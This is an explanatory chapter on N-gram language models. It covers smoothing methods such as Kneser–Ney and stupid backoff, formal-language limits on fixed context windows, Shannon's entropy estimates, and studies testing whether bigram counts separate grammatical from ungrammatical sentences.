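
A word's overall frequency can be a poor predictor of whether it comes next in a new context. "Francisco" may be common in a newspaper, but it nearly always follows "San", so it is a bad guess after a context the model has never seen. Backoff and interpolation both still give it a relatively high probability there because it is frequent overall.

In 1995 Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney replaced the frequency of a word with the number of different contexts it follows:

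P_cont(word) = different contexts before the word / different pairs in the corpus

The small corpus has 12 different pairs. "The" occurs after the start mark, "chased" and "saw", so it has a probability of 3/12. "Slept" occurs only after "dog", so it has a probability of 1/12. This makes "the" three times as likely as "slept", down from five times under plain frequency.

The full formula subtracts a fixed discount D from every count above zero and uses the savings for the new distribution. This is the interpolated version that Chen and Goodman preferred:

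P(word | context) = max(count(context word) − D, 0) / count(context) + D × T / count(context) × P_cont(word)

T is the number of different items that follow the context. A standard estimate for the discount is D = n₁ / (n₁ + 2n₂), which is 9/13 here, or about 0.69. Two different items follow "cat", and the model subtracts 9/13 of a count from each, which leaves 9/13 of the probability to redistribute. It assigns 1/12 of that to "slept", or 0.058, and 3/12 to "the", or 0.17. The whole sentence "the cat slept" has a probability of about 0.007, or roughly one in 150 sentences.

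Counting contexts also lets the smoothed model predict each word as often overall as it occurs in the corpus, as Kneser and Ney intended. The subtraction takes D from a word for every different context it follows, so "the" loses 3D and "slept" loses D. The second term of the formula redistributes a total of 12D. To replace the losses exactly, it must give "the" 3/12 of that total and "slept" 1/12, which are the values of P_cont.

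### Stupid backoff

These adjustments become expensive when the counts run into the billions. Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) built models for machine translation from up to 2 trillion tokens, with as many as 300 billion N-grams, and introduced a much cruder method that they called "stupid backoff". It leaves the counts as they are. If a sequence is missing, it drops the first word of the context and multiplies the result by a fixed number, usually 0.4:

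S(word | context) = count(context word) / count(context), if the count is above zero

S(word | context) = 0.4 × S(word | shorter context), if the count is zero

At the last step, S is the word's relative frequency. "Slept" makes up 1/16 of the items in the small corpus, so its score after "cat" is 0.4 × 1/16, or 0.025. "The" makes up 5/16 and scores 0.125. Given "the cat", the method gives "the" five times the score of "slept". "The cat the" is possible in English, as in "the cat the dog chased slept", but it is rare, and "the" is clearly the worse guess here.

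Later words can partly make up for this. "The cat the" scores poorly as a complete sentence because "the" never comes before the end mark in the corpus. But stupid backoff gives the bad sentence "the cat the bird" a score of 2/5 × 0.125 × 1/5, or 0.01, which is the same score it gives the good sentence "the cat slept" (2/5 × 0.025).

The letter S replaces P because the scores aren't probabilities. When the previous word is "cat", "saw" and the end mark each keep their full 1/2 and the other six items add 0.3, so the total is 1.3. A translation program can still use these scores if it only has to rank candidates. Brants and colleagues found that the method's quality approached that of Kneser–Ney.

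### What the smoothed values rest on

The table shows what each method makes of the same two occurrences of "cat".

| Method | "saw" after "cat" | "slept" after "cat" | "the" after "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative frequency | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Add-one | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Katz backoff | 0.22 | 0.046 | 0.23 |
| Kneser–Ney | 0.21 | 0.058 | 0.17 |
| Stupid backoff (scores) | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.125 |

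Anyone with the corpus can check the first row by finding the two places where "cat" occurs. This doesn't work for the other rows. A reader can repeat the arithmetic behind 0.058, but "cat slept" never occurs in the text. The number comes from the counts and an assumption about what new text will be like.

Add-one assumes that all missing continuations are equally likely. Katz's method and stupid backoff assume that a word that is common overall is also likely in a new context, while Kneser–Ney assumes this of words that occur in many different contexts. The corpus can't prove these assumptions about language, or at least about texts, but they allow the model to generalize beyond it. Pereira compares raw relative frequencies to a curve that passes through every point on a graph. Such a curve usually predicts new points worse than a simpler curve that misses some of the old ones.

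The assumptions are rough. Preferring common words is right for "burnish the" and wrong for "cat the", and the method can't distinguish the two cases. It can even disregard good evidence that a pair is rare. In Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, about 6 percent of the words are "the" and 3 percent are "of". If word order were random, a million words of such text would contain "the of" about 1,800 times, so a count of zero would be strong evidence that "of" rarely follows "the" in English. Backoff handles "the of" like any other unseen pair, and because "of" is so common, gives it an especially large share of the probability for unseen words after "the".

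People would probably accept "the cat slept" because cats and dogs are similar and the corpus contains "the dog slept". None of these methods uses that similarity, even though "dog" and "cat" both follow "the" and come before a verb in this tiny corpus. The smoothed probability of "slept" after "cat" depends on "slept" and on "cat" separately. If the third sentence had been "the bird slept", the Katz, Kneser–Ney and stupid backoff formulas would still handle "slept" after "cat" in the same way. Class-based N-gram models address this by grouping similar words, but Jurafsky and Martin report that this added little once a model had good smoothing.

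### Comparing the methods on held-out text

Researchers have to compare the assumptions on held-out text, because the corpus can't show which is best. Early tests were small. Katz compared three methods on 100 sentences, and Katz's own had a trigram perplexity of 88, slightly better than the other two at 89 and 91. Chen and Goodman's comparison in the late 1990s was the first thorough one and remains the classic, although it dates from when N-gram models were the best language models available.

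They used four collections: the one-million-word Brown corpus of mixed American English, telephone conversations, broadcast news, and more than 200 million words of newspaper and agency text. The training sets ranged from 100 sentences to 10 million. For each one, they set aside three more blocks of 2,500 sentences, two for choosing settings such as D and λ and one for testing. The settings mattered a great deal, since a bad choice could worsen the result by a few hundredths of a bit per word to more than a bit.

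Kneser–Ney and a modified version of it had the lowest cross-entropy on every corpus and at every size, for both bigrams and trigrams. Katz's method and a well-tuned form of interpolation generally came next. Interpolation did better than Katz's method with little text and worse with a lot, so a test at a single size, like Katz's own, could have made either look better. Add-one was usually much worse than even the simple interpolation used as a baseline.

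To find out why Kneser–Ney performed best, Chen and Goodman trained trigram models on 75 million words and sorted the trigrams of a 10-million-word test text by their training counts. Kneser–Ney did well on frequent trigrams, but not exceptionally well. Its advantage came from rare trigrams, especially those with a count of zero, where it spread the probability more accurately over the possible words. Unseen trigrams accounted for so much of the cross-entropy that this was enough to give it the best overall result. The number of different contexts a word had appeared in was therefore a better guide to new text than the number of times it had occurred.

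The test also supported subtracting a fixed amount from each count. The ideal discount rose quickly over the lowest counts and then levelled off, so the modified version uses separate discounts for counts of one, two, and three or more. This version became the standard baseline for N-gram models. Better smoothing also reduced errors in speech recognition, though the largest difference in word error rate that Chen and Goodman reported was only about one percentage point.

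All of this holds for test text of the same kind as the training text. Jurafsky and Martin's samples from models of Shakespeare share hardly any phrases, even short ones, with their samples from models of the *Wall Street Journal*. Smoothing keeps a Shakespeare model from giving a newspaper sentence a probability of zero, but it can't make the model predict newspaper text well.

### Smoothing in neural language models

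Neural language models normally give every token some probability, so they don't need smoothing to get rid of zeros. They can still fit their training text too closely, and a common remedy, label smoothing, is related to add-one smoothing. Ordinary training pushes the network to put all the probability on the token that came next. Label smoothing also penalises the network for straying too far from an even spread over the whole vocabulary.

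Malagutti, Buinovskij and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of n-gram Smoothing in the Age of Neural Networks*, proved that for an N-gram model this penalty has the same effect as adding a fixed amount λ to every count. If γ is the strength of the penalty and V again includes the end mark, then

λ = γ / V

In the small corpus, add-one smoothing exactly matches a penalty of strength 8 if the penalty has the same weight in every context. If the program instead applies the penalty at each word of the text, it adds proportionally more to the counts in frequent contexts.

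Add-one was among the worst methods for N-gram models, so Malagutti and colleagues asked whether the better ones could also be turned into penalties. Their general procedure smooths the N-gram frequencies of the training text, then adds terms to the training objective that reflect where smoothing raised or lowered a probability. The network stays the same and, unlike in the COUNT method, gets no extra input.

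Malagutti and colleagues tried this on small transformers, using only bigram counts. On WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, the average perplexity over five training runs was 147.1 without the penalty. The add-λ version lowered it to 142.1, Kneser–Ney to 142.3 and interpolation to 137.4. Interpolation also came first in a German-to-English translation test, where it raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 32.9 to 33.7. Kneser–Ney had been the best way to fill the gaps in a table of counts, but it had no such lead as a correction to a network that already makes its own predictions for unseen sequences. Most of the tests used small data sets, and the researchers caution that the gains may not justify the extra computing.

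## How much of a language fits in a window of N words?

Smoothing changes the numbers in the table but doesn't lengthen the context. Under every method described so far, the probability of the next word depends on at most the N−1 words before it. The context and the word to predict fit in a window N words wide that slides along the sentence. A model with this limit can't capture some patterns, and we can identify exactly which ones using formal language theory, the branch of mathematics that studies sets of strings. Shannon tried in 1951 to answer the separate question of how much the limit worsens prediction.

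### Languages defined by their N-grams

In formal language theory, a language is a set of strings. An unsmoothed N-gram model defines such a set, consisting of the strings to which it gives a probability above zero. A string belongs to the set if every N-gram in it, including those with start and end marks, occurs in the training corpus.

A language of this kind is called "strictly local". Rogers and Pullum (2011), in *Aural pattern recognition experiments and the subregular hierarchy*, define it by a list of permitted sequences of some fixed length. The language contains every string made up only of sequences on the list. One of their examples is "ding dong" repeated any number of times, which needs four pairs: the start mark followed by "ding", "ding dong", "dong ding", and "dong" followed by the end mark. For the bigram model of the three-sentence corpus, the list is the 12 different pairs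 in the table.

*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) places strictly local languages at the lowest level of a hierarchy, directly above the finite languages. A strictly local language can still be infinite. For example, the small bigram model allows "the dog chased the cat", "the dog chased the dog chased the cat", and so on without end.

### The exchange test

To show that no list of N-grams defines a language, we would seem to need to try every list. A simpler test avoids this. Take two strings in the language that share a run of N−1 words, cut both of them right after the run, and exchange the endings. If the language is strictly local for that N, the new strings must also belong to it. In symbols, where x is the shared run:

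if u₁ x v₁ and u₂ x v₂ are in the language, so is u₁ x v₂

This works because a window would have to be N+1 words wide to cover both a word before x and a word after it. Every N-gram in the new string therefore comes from one of the two old strings and is already on the list.

In the small corpus, "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat saw the bird" share the pair "the cat". Exchanging their endings gives "the dog chased the cat saw the bird" and "the cat". A trigram model must allow both, although neither is an English sentence. It allows only these two strings and the three sentences of the corpus. With N = 4, no exchanges are possible, so the model allows only the three original sentences.

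A larger N removes ungrammatical strings, but it also removes grammatical ones. For example, the trigram model excludes "the dog chased the bird", which the bigram model allows. Chomsky (1956) argued in *Three Models for the Description of Language* that, for English, the model excludes more and more grammatical sentences as the context grows, while still allowing vast numbers of ungrammatical strings.

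Conversely, any language that passes the test for some N is strictly local. *Abstract Characterizations*, a chapter of an online textbook, proves this by showing that a target string must be in the language if all its N-grams occur there. The proof starts with a string from the language that opens with the same N−1 words as the target. Exchanging its ending with that of a string in the language that contains the target's next N-gram gives a string that is also in the language and matches the target for one more word. Repeating this up to the end mark produces the target.

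### Patterns that fail

An N-gram model can forbid a word, but in general it can't require one. Consider all strings of A's and B's that contain at least one B. One of them, AABAA, begins and ends with AA. Replacing what follows the first AA with what follows the last AA, which is nothing, leaves just AA. A trigram model that allows AABAA must therefore allow AA, which has no B. The same argument applies to longer windows, using longer runs of A. Rogers and Pullum use this example to design experiments on animals, since an animal that remembered only the last few sounds could not learn that a B has to occur somewhere.

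The model can't generally limit a word to one occurrence either. The textbook chapter illustrates this with particles that turn a statement into a yes-no question and appear only once in a sentence. If such a particle can stand anywhere, exchanging the endings of two sentences can produce a sentence with two particles. But the Mandarin particle *ma* comes at the end of the sentence, so a bigram model can limit it to one occurrence by allowing only the end mark after it. This doesn't work for the particle *-tu* in some dialects of Quebec French, because it attaches to the main verb, which has no fixed place in the sentence.

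### Agreement at a distance

English verbs in the present tense agree with their subjects: "I fiddle", but "she fiddles". The essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning* moves the subject and verb apart by repeating a word:

- I never, ever, ever, … fiddle around in any way with electrical equipment.
- She never, ever, ever, … fiddles around in any way with electrical equipment.

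Both sentences are grammatical with any number of "ever"s, and swapping their verbs makes both ungrammatical. If each sentence has N−1 "ever"s, the two share a run of N−1 words, so an N-gram model that allows both must also allow the ungrammatical string that begins "I never, ever, …, ever fiddles". This is true for every N, so no N-gram model allows exactly the right sentences.

The n-gram models people use can fail even on short sentences. In "I never, ever fiddle", a trigram model predicts the verb from "never ever", so a single "ever" is enough to push the subject out of its window. For a 5-gram model, it takes three "ever"s.

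Smoothing may change the probabilities of "fiddle" and "fiddles" after a run of "ever"s, but it doesn't help, because they remain the same whether the subject is "I" or "she". If the model favours the right verb after "I", it favours the wrong one after "she" by the same margin. The ∞-gram model of Liu and colleagues has no fixed N, but its context can't be longer than the longest match in its corpus. If a sentence has more "ever"s in a row than the corpus contains anywhere, the subject drops out of that model's context too.

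Ordinary phrases can separate a subject from its verb just as well as the artificial repetition of "ever". In a footnote to *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky considers strings of the form "the man who … are here", with a verb phrase of any length in the gap. The first n words of such a string can begin a grammatical sentence and the last n words can end one, but the string as a whole is ungrammatical.

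### One fact is enough to remember

Choosing correctly between "fiddle" and "fiddles" takes very little memory, because it only requires keeping track of which subject opened the sentence. A finite-state machine can do this. It has a fixed number of states and moves from one to another as it reads each word, and a state can stand for any fact about the words so far.

| State | Word | Next state |
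|---|---|---|
| start | I | subject was "I" |
| start | she | subject was "she" |
| subject was "I" | never, ever | subject was "I" |
| subject was "I" | fiddle | finish |
| subject was "she" | never, ever | subject was "she" |
| subject was "she" | fiddles | finish |

This machine has four states and handles any number of "ever"s. In *Three Models*, Chomsky described one with the same design. It produces a run of *b*'s with an *a* at each end or a *c* at each end, but never an *a* at one end and a *c* at the other. Chomsky used it to show that finite-state machines can do everything N-gram models can, and some things that no N-gram model can.

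An N-gram model is a finite-state machine whose state is always the last N−1 words, so counting word sequences in a corpus is enough to build it. Counting is not enough to build a machine that keeps track of the subject, because the corpus doesn't mark the subject as the word to keep. A person has to specify that, or a program has to discover it.

Rogers and Pullum describe several classes of languages between the strictly local ones and the full range of finite-state ones. The first class requires only slightly more powerful devices, which keep a checklist of the N-grams that have occurred anywhere in the string. Even if it tracked only pairs of words, such a device could reject a sentence that contains both "I never" and "ever fiddles".

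Pullum (2011) argues in *On the mathematical foundations of Syntactic Structures* that linguists have often confused finite-state languages with strictly local ones. The only infinite finite-state language that *Syntactic Structures* presents contains sentences such as "the old old man comes" and "the old old men come". The noun is next to the verb, so a list of permitted word pairs is enough to define the language. Pullum finds the same confusion in a later textbook and in research on animals, where it led to claims that monkeys could learn finite-state languages of any kind.

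### Chomsky's argument against all finite-state machines

Chomsky's best-known argument against N-gram models also applies to any other machine with a fixed number of states. It uses sentences with so many dependencies open at once that no such machine could keep track of them all.

A dependency, in Chomsky's sense, links two positions in a sentence. Changing the word at the first position makes the sentence ungrammatical, and changing the word at the second repairs it. In "the man is arriving", replacing "man" with "men" requires replacing "is" with "are". Dependencies are nested when the last one to open is the first to close, like brackets within brackets.

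A made-up language of *a*'s and *b*'s shows why nesting is hard. Each of its strings is a sequence followed by the same sequence in reverse, as in *abba* or *aabbaa*. There are 2ᵐ possible first halves of m letters, and each requires a different second half. If a machine were in the same state after two different first halves, it would accept the same endings after both, including a wrong one. It therefore needs at least 2ᵐ states to handle first halves of m letters. Since m has no upper limit, no fixed number of states is enough.

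Chomsky then turned to English, both in *Three Models* and in a short report from the same year, *On the Limits of Finite-State Description*. The examples were "If S₁, then S₂", "Either S₃, or S₄" and "The man who said that S₅, is arriving today". Each S stands for a declarative sentence, which may itself have one of these forms. Putting the third inside the second and the second inside the first gives:

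If either the man who said that the dog slept is arriving today or the cat slept, then the bird slept.

"If", "either" and "man" open dependencies that "is", "or" and "then" close in reverse order. This nesting can continue without limit, so English seems to contain the same kind of pattern as the mirror-image language. Chomsky concluded that English is not a finite-state language.

Pullum objects that Chomsky never completed the proof that English is not finite-state. "If" doesn't need "then", and "either" can occur without "or", so these pairs don't create the strict dependencies that the argument requires. Even if they did, finding a pattern inside English that isn't finite-state wouldn't show that English as a whole isn't. The set of all strings of *a*'s and *b*'s contains the mirror-image language, yet it is finite-state, and even strictly local. A sound proof has to isolate the pattern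 using an operation that always turns a finite-state language into another finite-state language.

Relative clauses make such a proof possible. Take the strings made of "the cat", then "the dog" any number of times, then "knew" any number of times, and finally "slept". A finite-state machine can recognise this pattern. The strings shared by two finite-state languages also form a finite-state language, so if English were finite-state, the English sentences that fit the pattern would form one too. Those sentences have one "knew" for every "the dog": "the cat slept", "the cat the dog knew slept", "the cat the dog the dog knew knew slept" and so on. After enough repetitions of "the dog", a finite-state machine that accepts them all must return to a state it was in after fewer repetitions. Its behaviour is the same for both numbers from then on, so it will also accept some string with the wrong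 number of "knew"s.

### People handle only shallow nesting

This proof assumes that all of these sentences are English, whatever their length. Hardly anyone can follow the one with two "knew"s at first hearing, and sentences with more levels are hopeless to follow. Rogers and Pullum say the same of strings like "people people left left", which means that people whom other people left also left. In writing, clauses nested in the middle of other clauses go about three deep at most, and in speech even two levels are very rare. If English itself limits nesting to some depth, the proof fails and a finite-state machine could cover the language.

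Chomsky anticipated this reply. A limit on nesting would make English finite-state, as would a rule that every sentence must have fewer than a million words. But *Syntactic Structures* argues that the resulting grammar would be too complex to be useful, whereas a recursive grammar, which lets a rule apply to its own output, is simple. As a rough illustration, with three kinds of dependency and at most three open at once, a finite-state machine has to distinguish 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 situations. A computer can easily handle that many, but the machine needs a separate copy of the rules for clauses in each situation, while the recursive grammar states them once. The argument is therefore about which description of English is best, and it doesn't rule out a finite-state one.

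The reply about shallow nesting doesn't work for N-gram models, because "I never, ever, ever fiddle" has only one dependency and people get it right without effort. To defend N-gram models, we would have to limit sentence length instead. Rogers and Pullum note that every finite language is strictly local if the window is one symbol longer than the longest string, but a model with a window that long would amount to a list of sentences.

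### Shannon's measurements

None of this says how often the missing patterns matter. A window of a few words could miss them and still capture most of what makes English predictable. Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), measured this for letters. The N-gram entropy F_N is the average uncertainty about the next letter when the N−1 letters before it are known:

F_N = −Σ p(context, letter) × log₂ p(letter | context)

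F_N is defined using the probabilities of the language rather than those of one corpus, so it is the lowest cross-entropy that any N-gram model of letters could reach, even with unlimited training text.

Shannon calculated the first few values from published frequency tables. With 26 equally likely letters, the uncertainty is 4.70 bits per letter. Letter frequencies reduce it to 4.14 bits, letter pairs to 3.56 and letter triples to about 3.3. There were no tables for longer sequences, so he used word frequencies to estimate 11.82 bits per word, or 2.62 bits per letter for words averaging 4.5 letters.

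To go further, Shannon replaced the tables with people, who know a great deal about which letters are likely without having counted them. In one test, a person guessed a short passage letter by letter, hearing the right answer after each mistake, and got 89 of 129 letters and spaces right. Most errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in the most ways.

In the main experiment, the person kept guessing each letter until they got it right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. He used 100 samples of 15 letters from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, plus a test with about 100 letters of context. The person could consult frequency tables and a dictionary.

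The guess numbers contain as much information as the text. A perfect twin, who would always make the same guesses in the same order, could recover the text from the numbers alone. The spread of the guess numbers therefore limits the entropy of the text. If qᵢ is the share of letters that took i guesses, then

Σ i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i ≤ F_N ≤ −Σ qᵢ × log₂ qᵢ

A simple case shows why there are two bounds. Suppose the first guess at a letter is right 80 percent of the time and the second guess is right the rest of the time. If every letter is an 80–20 choice between two letters, the entropy is 0.72 bits per letter, the upper bound. If instead 60 percent of the letters are certain and the other 40 percent are even choices between two letters, the guesses would look the same, but the entropy would be only 0.4 bits per letter, the lower bound.

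These are some of Shannon's results, counting the space as a 27th letter. The first two rows come from frequency tables instead of a person's guesses.

| Letters of context | Right on first guess | Lower bound, bits | Upper bound, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 3.19 | 4.03 |
| 1 | 29% | 2.50 | 3.42 |
| 2 | 36% | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 51% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 66% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 60% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
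| about 100 | 80% | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The samples were small, which explains why 14 letters of context seem to help less than seven. The lower bound also strictly holds only for a perfect guesser, though Shannon thought another error in the opposite direction more than made up for this. The general trend is still clear enough. Most of the fall happens within the first seven letters or so, but the last row, with 100 letters of context, is lower again at roughly one bit per letter. That is about 18 words, far more context than an ordinary N-gram table uses.

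### Does the gain ever stop?

Shannon's figures stop at 100 letters. Later researchers used computer models, whose cross-entropy gives an upper bound on the entropy of the text. Fermat's Library, a site that annotates scientific papers, mentions a bound of 1.75 bits from a team at IBM in the 1990s. That is higher than Shannon's 1.3, so it didn't narrow the range.

Large language models can use much longer contexts. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used four of them to play Shannon's game on web pages. With 100 characters of context, the entropy estimates were within Shannon's bounds. They declined slowly as the context grew to about 10,000 characters, or nearly 2,000 words, with no sign of levelling off. Poetry was harder to predict, and its estimates seemed to level off.

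Scheibner and colleagues also looked for long-range links without a language model, by counting which characters occur together at a given distance. The links were strong over 5 to 10 characters, but weak ones remained over thousands of characters.

In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) extended the measurements to the openings of 500 books and 500 long scientific documents, covering up to about 131,000 tokens of each. They doubled the context twelve times, using four models from the Llama and Qwen families. Each doubling improved prediction by about four fifths as much as the one before.

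They also estimated how much information a stretch of text shares with the next stretch of the same length. If an N-gram model had produced the text, the last N−1 words would contain everything the past could reveal about the future, and the shared information would stop growing once the stretches were longer than that. Instead, it grew by a factor of about 1.5 each time the length doubled. If this continued forever, no finite N could describe English. The measurements rule out only windows shorter than the longest stretches tested, though those were thousands of times longer than the context of a trigram model. They also rely on the models' probabilities as a stand-in for those of the language.

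### Low entropy and missing structure

The first few words of context improve prediction the most. In the *Wall Street Journal* test, one word of context lowered the cross-entropy by 2.5 bits per word, and a second lowered it by only 0.6 more. The smaller second gain doesn't mean that a trigram model lacks only fine detail.

Entropy is an average over all words, however, and a rule of grammar may affect very few of them. Suppose that one word in 200 has to agree with something outside the trigram window, and that the model gives the right and wrong forms equal probability where a better model would be certain. Predicting all of these words correctly would lower the entropy by one bit per 200 words, or 0.005 bits per word. The trigram model's perplexity in the *Journal* test would fall only from 109 to about 108.6, so a model that can't handle long-distance agreement at all could score almost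 as well as one that handles it perfectly.

A gain from longer context doesn't have to come from grammar either. Scheibner and colleagues point out that a long text could become more predictable simply because its earlier parts reveal what kind of text it is, and so which words to expect. Lufkin and colleagues found evidence that the order of distant passages matters too. When they cut the earlier text into chunks and shuffled all but the nearest one, it became less useful for prediction, although nearly all the same words and phrases were still there. But this effect could reflect the course of a story or an argument as much as any rule about sentences.

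Scheibner and colleagues' study also shows that a good average score can be a poor guide to how well a model has learned particular rules. Three of the four models agreed almost perfectly on contexts longer than 1,000 characters but differed a good deal on those below 100, where spelling and grammar should matter most. The researchers suggest that a model can compress long texts well while missing some of this short-range structure.

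## Can N-gram counts tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones?

A more direct test of grammar than entropy takes two strings of words, one grammatical and one not, and checks which of them a model rates as more probable. Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* contains the best-known pair:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Both strings are nonsense, but Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018) note in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously* that English speakers accept the first as a sentence, say it with normal intonation and remember it after hearing it once or twice. Speakers read the second in a flat voice, like a list, and have trouble remembering it even after several repetitions.

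### The argument and its hidden premise

Chomsky assumed that neither string, nor any part of either, had ever occurred in English. A statistical model would then rule out both on the same grounds, although only one is ungrammatical. In 1969 Chomsky went further and called the "probability of a sentence" an "entirely useless" notion under any known interpretation. In *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, the computer scientist Peter Norvig reconstructs the reasoning: people produce new sentences all the time, and every interpretation Chomsky knew of would give a new sentence a probability of zero.

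Pereira points out that this argument depends on the unstated premise that a model must give zero probability to anything absent from its training data. That is true of models that use relative frequencies, but not of smoothed ones. Kornai, in *The counterrevolutionary*, traces the mistake to confusing a string's frequency in a corpus with its probability.

Chomsky was also wrong to suppose, in 1956, that no two words of the sentence had ever occurred together. Kornai found "colorless green" in a mining school's journal from 1887, "ideas sleep" in a book from 1868 and "sleep furiously" in one from 1932. According to Norvig, every two-word part had already appeared in print.

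### Smoothing alone gives a tie

Suppose Chomsky had been right about the facts, and no pair of neighbouring words in either string had ever occurred, including the pairs with the start and end marks. Katz's method would then give every pair the value α(context) × P(word). In both strings, the same five words each serve once as a context and once as the word to predict, while the start mark is only a context and the end mark is only predicted. The two products would therefore have the same factors in a different order, so the strings would be equally probable. Add-one, Kneser–Ney and stupid backoff would also score the two strings equally.

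Smoothing thus removes the zeros, but the model still treats the two strings alike, which was Chomsky's complaint. To separate them, a model needs either some pairs that occur in its training text, as in Norvig's reply to Chomsky, or a way to judge missing pairs by similar ones, as in Pereira's.

Norvig built a simple model with Laplacian smoothing, the family that includes add-one, from books published between 1800 and 1954. The cut-off date kept Chomsky's sentence out of the corpus. The model assigned the grammatical string about 10,000 times the probability of its reversal. Smoothing alone would give a tie or near tie, so the difference must come mainly from word sequences that occur in the books.

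### What hidden word classes add

Pereira's model came from newspaper text and gave a ratio of about 200,000 to 1. It is a bigram model in the sense that it looks at only one previous word, but it doesn't link that word to the next one directly. The previous word leads to one of 16 classes, and the class produces the next word:

P(word | previous word) = Σ P(class | previous word) × P(word | class)

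The sum runs over all the classes. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a full bigram table has 100 million entries, while this model needs only about 320,000 probabilities. That is too few to record every pair separately, so the model has to pool evidence from words that behave alike.

The three-sentence corpus from earlier shows the effect if we sort its contexts by hand into three classes and add up the counts in each.

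| Class | Contexts that lead to it | What the class produces |
|---|---|---|
| A | start mark, chased, saw | the 1 |
| B | the | dog 2/5, cat 2/5, bird 1/5 |
| C | dog, cat, bird, slept | end mark 1/2, chased 1/6, saw 1/6, slept 1/6 |

"Slept" now has a probability of 1/6 after "cat", although the pair never occurs, because "cat" is in the same class as "dog". "The" has a probability of zero after "cat", whereas Katz's method, Kneser–Ney and stupid backoff all ranked it above "slept". The sentence "The cat slept" has a probability of 1/30. Sharing a class also causes errors, since "chased" now has a probability of 1/6 after "slept". Pereira's model can reduce such errors because each word may lead to several classes with different probabilities.

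Kornai observes that Chomsky's sentence consists of very common kinds of word pair: adjective and adjective, adjective and noun, noun and verb, verb and adverb. Only the particular word combinations are unusual. A model that groups words into classes can learn the common patterns even when the combinations are rare. Pereira's model did this with classes learned from the text by expectation-maximisation, without anyone labelling nouns or verbs.

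Because the classes are hidden variables, Pereira's result supports statistical models in general more than it supports counting. The model also has a context of only one word, so it fails on "I never, ever fiddle" just as an ordinary bigram model does.

### All 120 orders of five words

A single pair of sentences is weak evidence. Sprouse and colleagues built an ordinary trigram model from the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words. The model also gave Chomsky's sentence a higher probability than its reversal, but only by a factor of about 38. They then tested all 120 possible orders of the five words.

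They paired every word order with every other, which made 7,140 pairs, and collected four human judgements on each pair. They then ranked the orders with the Elo system, which rates chess players by their wins and losses. Three orders ranked above Chomsky's original, including "green colorless ideas sleep furiously".

The trigram model disagreed with people on 35 percent of the comparisons between Chomsky's sentence and the other orders. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sentence word by word and carries information forward, disagreed on 12 percent. Sprouse and colleagues explain that when a trigram and its bigrams are missing, the trigram model falls back on the frequencies of single words, which are the same for every order. The tie therefore also occurs in practice, but only for parts of the strings.

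### Forming questions

English forms many yes–no questions by moving an auxiliary verb such as "is" to the front of the sentence. "The lady who is there is eating" contains two of them, and only one can move:

- Is the lady who is there eating?
- Is the lady who there is eating?

The second question is ungrammatical because it moves the "is" of the relative clause instead of the one in the main clause. A rule such as "move the first 'is'" would produce this error. The correct rule depends on how the clauses fit together, which a bigram table doesn't represent.

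Chomsky and others argued that children know the correct form before they have heard examples of it, and so must have some inborn knowledge of grammar. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. In 2005 Reali and Christiansen challenged it in *Uncovering the Richness of the Stimulus*, arguing that the speech children hear contains indirect evidence about such questions, and that even a simple learner can use it.

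They trained their bigram model on 10,705 utterances that adults had addressed to children between 13 and 21 months old. None of the utterances was a question with a relative clause of this kind. They then wrote 100 pairs of questions like the two above, using only words from the corpus, and counted the model as correct if it gave the grammatical version a lower cross-entropy. It was correct on 96 pairs.

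### The source of the 96 percent

Kam, Stoyneshka and colleagues (2008), in *Bigrams and the Richness of the Stimulus*, investigated what information the model had used. They repeated the experiment with 9,643 utterances from the same collection and their own test questions, and the model chose correctly in 87 of 100 pairs. They then examined individual bigrams.

"Is the little boy who is crying hurt?" and the ungrammatical "Is the little boy who crying is hurt?" each contain only three bigrams that the other lacks. Reali and Christiansen smoothed the bigram probabilities by interpolation, giving equal weight to the probability of the bigram and that of its second word alone. These are the smoothed probabilities for the two questions, multiplied by 100,000.

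| Version | Bigrams that differ |
|---|---|
| Grammatical | who is 134.84, is crying 0.04, crying hurt 0.03 |
| Ungrammatical | who crying 0.04, crying is 7.18, is hurt 0.03 |

Five of the six word pairs never occur in the corpus, so their values depend only on the second word. "Is crying" and "who crying" therefore have the same value and cancel out, as do "crying hurt" and "is hurt". That leaves "who is" and "crying is". Both end in "is", but only "who is" occurs in the corpus, which makes the grammatical question about 19 times as probable.

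Every grammatical test question contained "who is" or "that is", and Kam and colleagues traced 80 of the 87 correct choices to these two bigrams. Neither bigram appeared in a relative clause in the corpus. All 12 cases of "who is" came from questions such as "Who is in there?", and all 23 cases of "that is" came from statements such as "That is a rose." The model did well because English happens to use "who" and "that" both as relative pronouns and in sentences like these.

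To confirm this, Kam and colleagues marked relative pronouns as separate words in one experiment, so that the "who" of a relative clause no longer counted as the "who" of a question. In another, they replaced relative pronouns with "the". They also tested other English questions that follow the same rule but have no "who is" or "that is", and 40 pairs of Dutch questions, in which the main verb moves to the front.

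| Test | Correct, % | Wrong, % | Tied, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat of the original experiment | 87 | 13 | 0 |
| Relative pronouns marked as separate words | 18 | 36 | 46 |
| "The" in place of relative pronouns | 18 | 37 | 45 |
| "Is the wagon your sister is pushing red?" | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| "Does the boy who plays the drum want a cookie?" | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| Dutch questions with a main verb in front | 32.5 | 55 | 12.5 |

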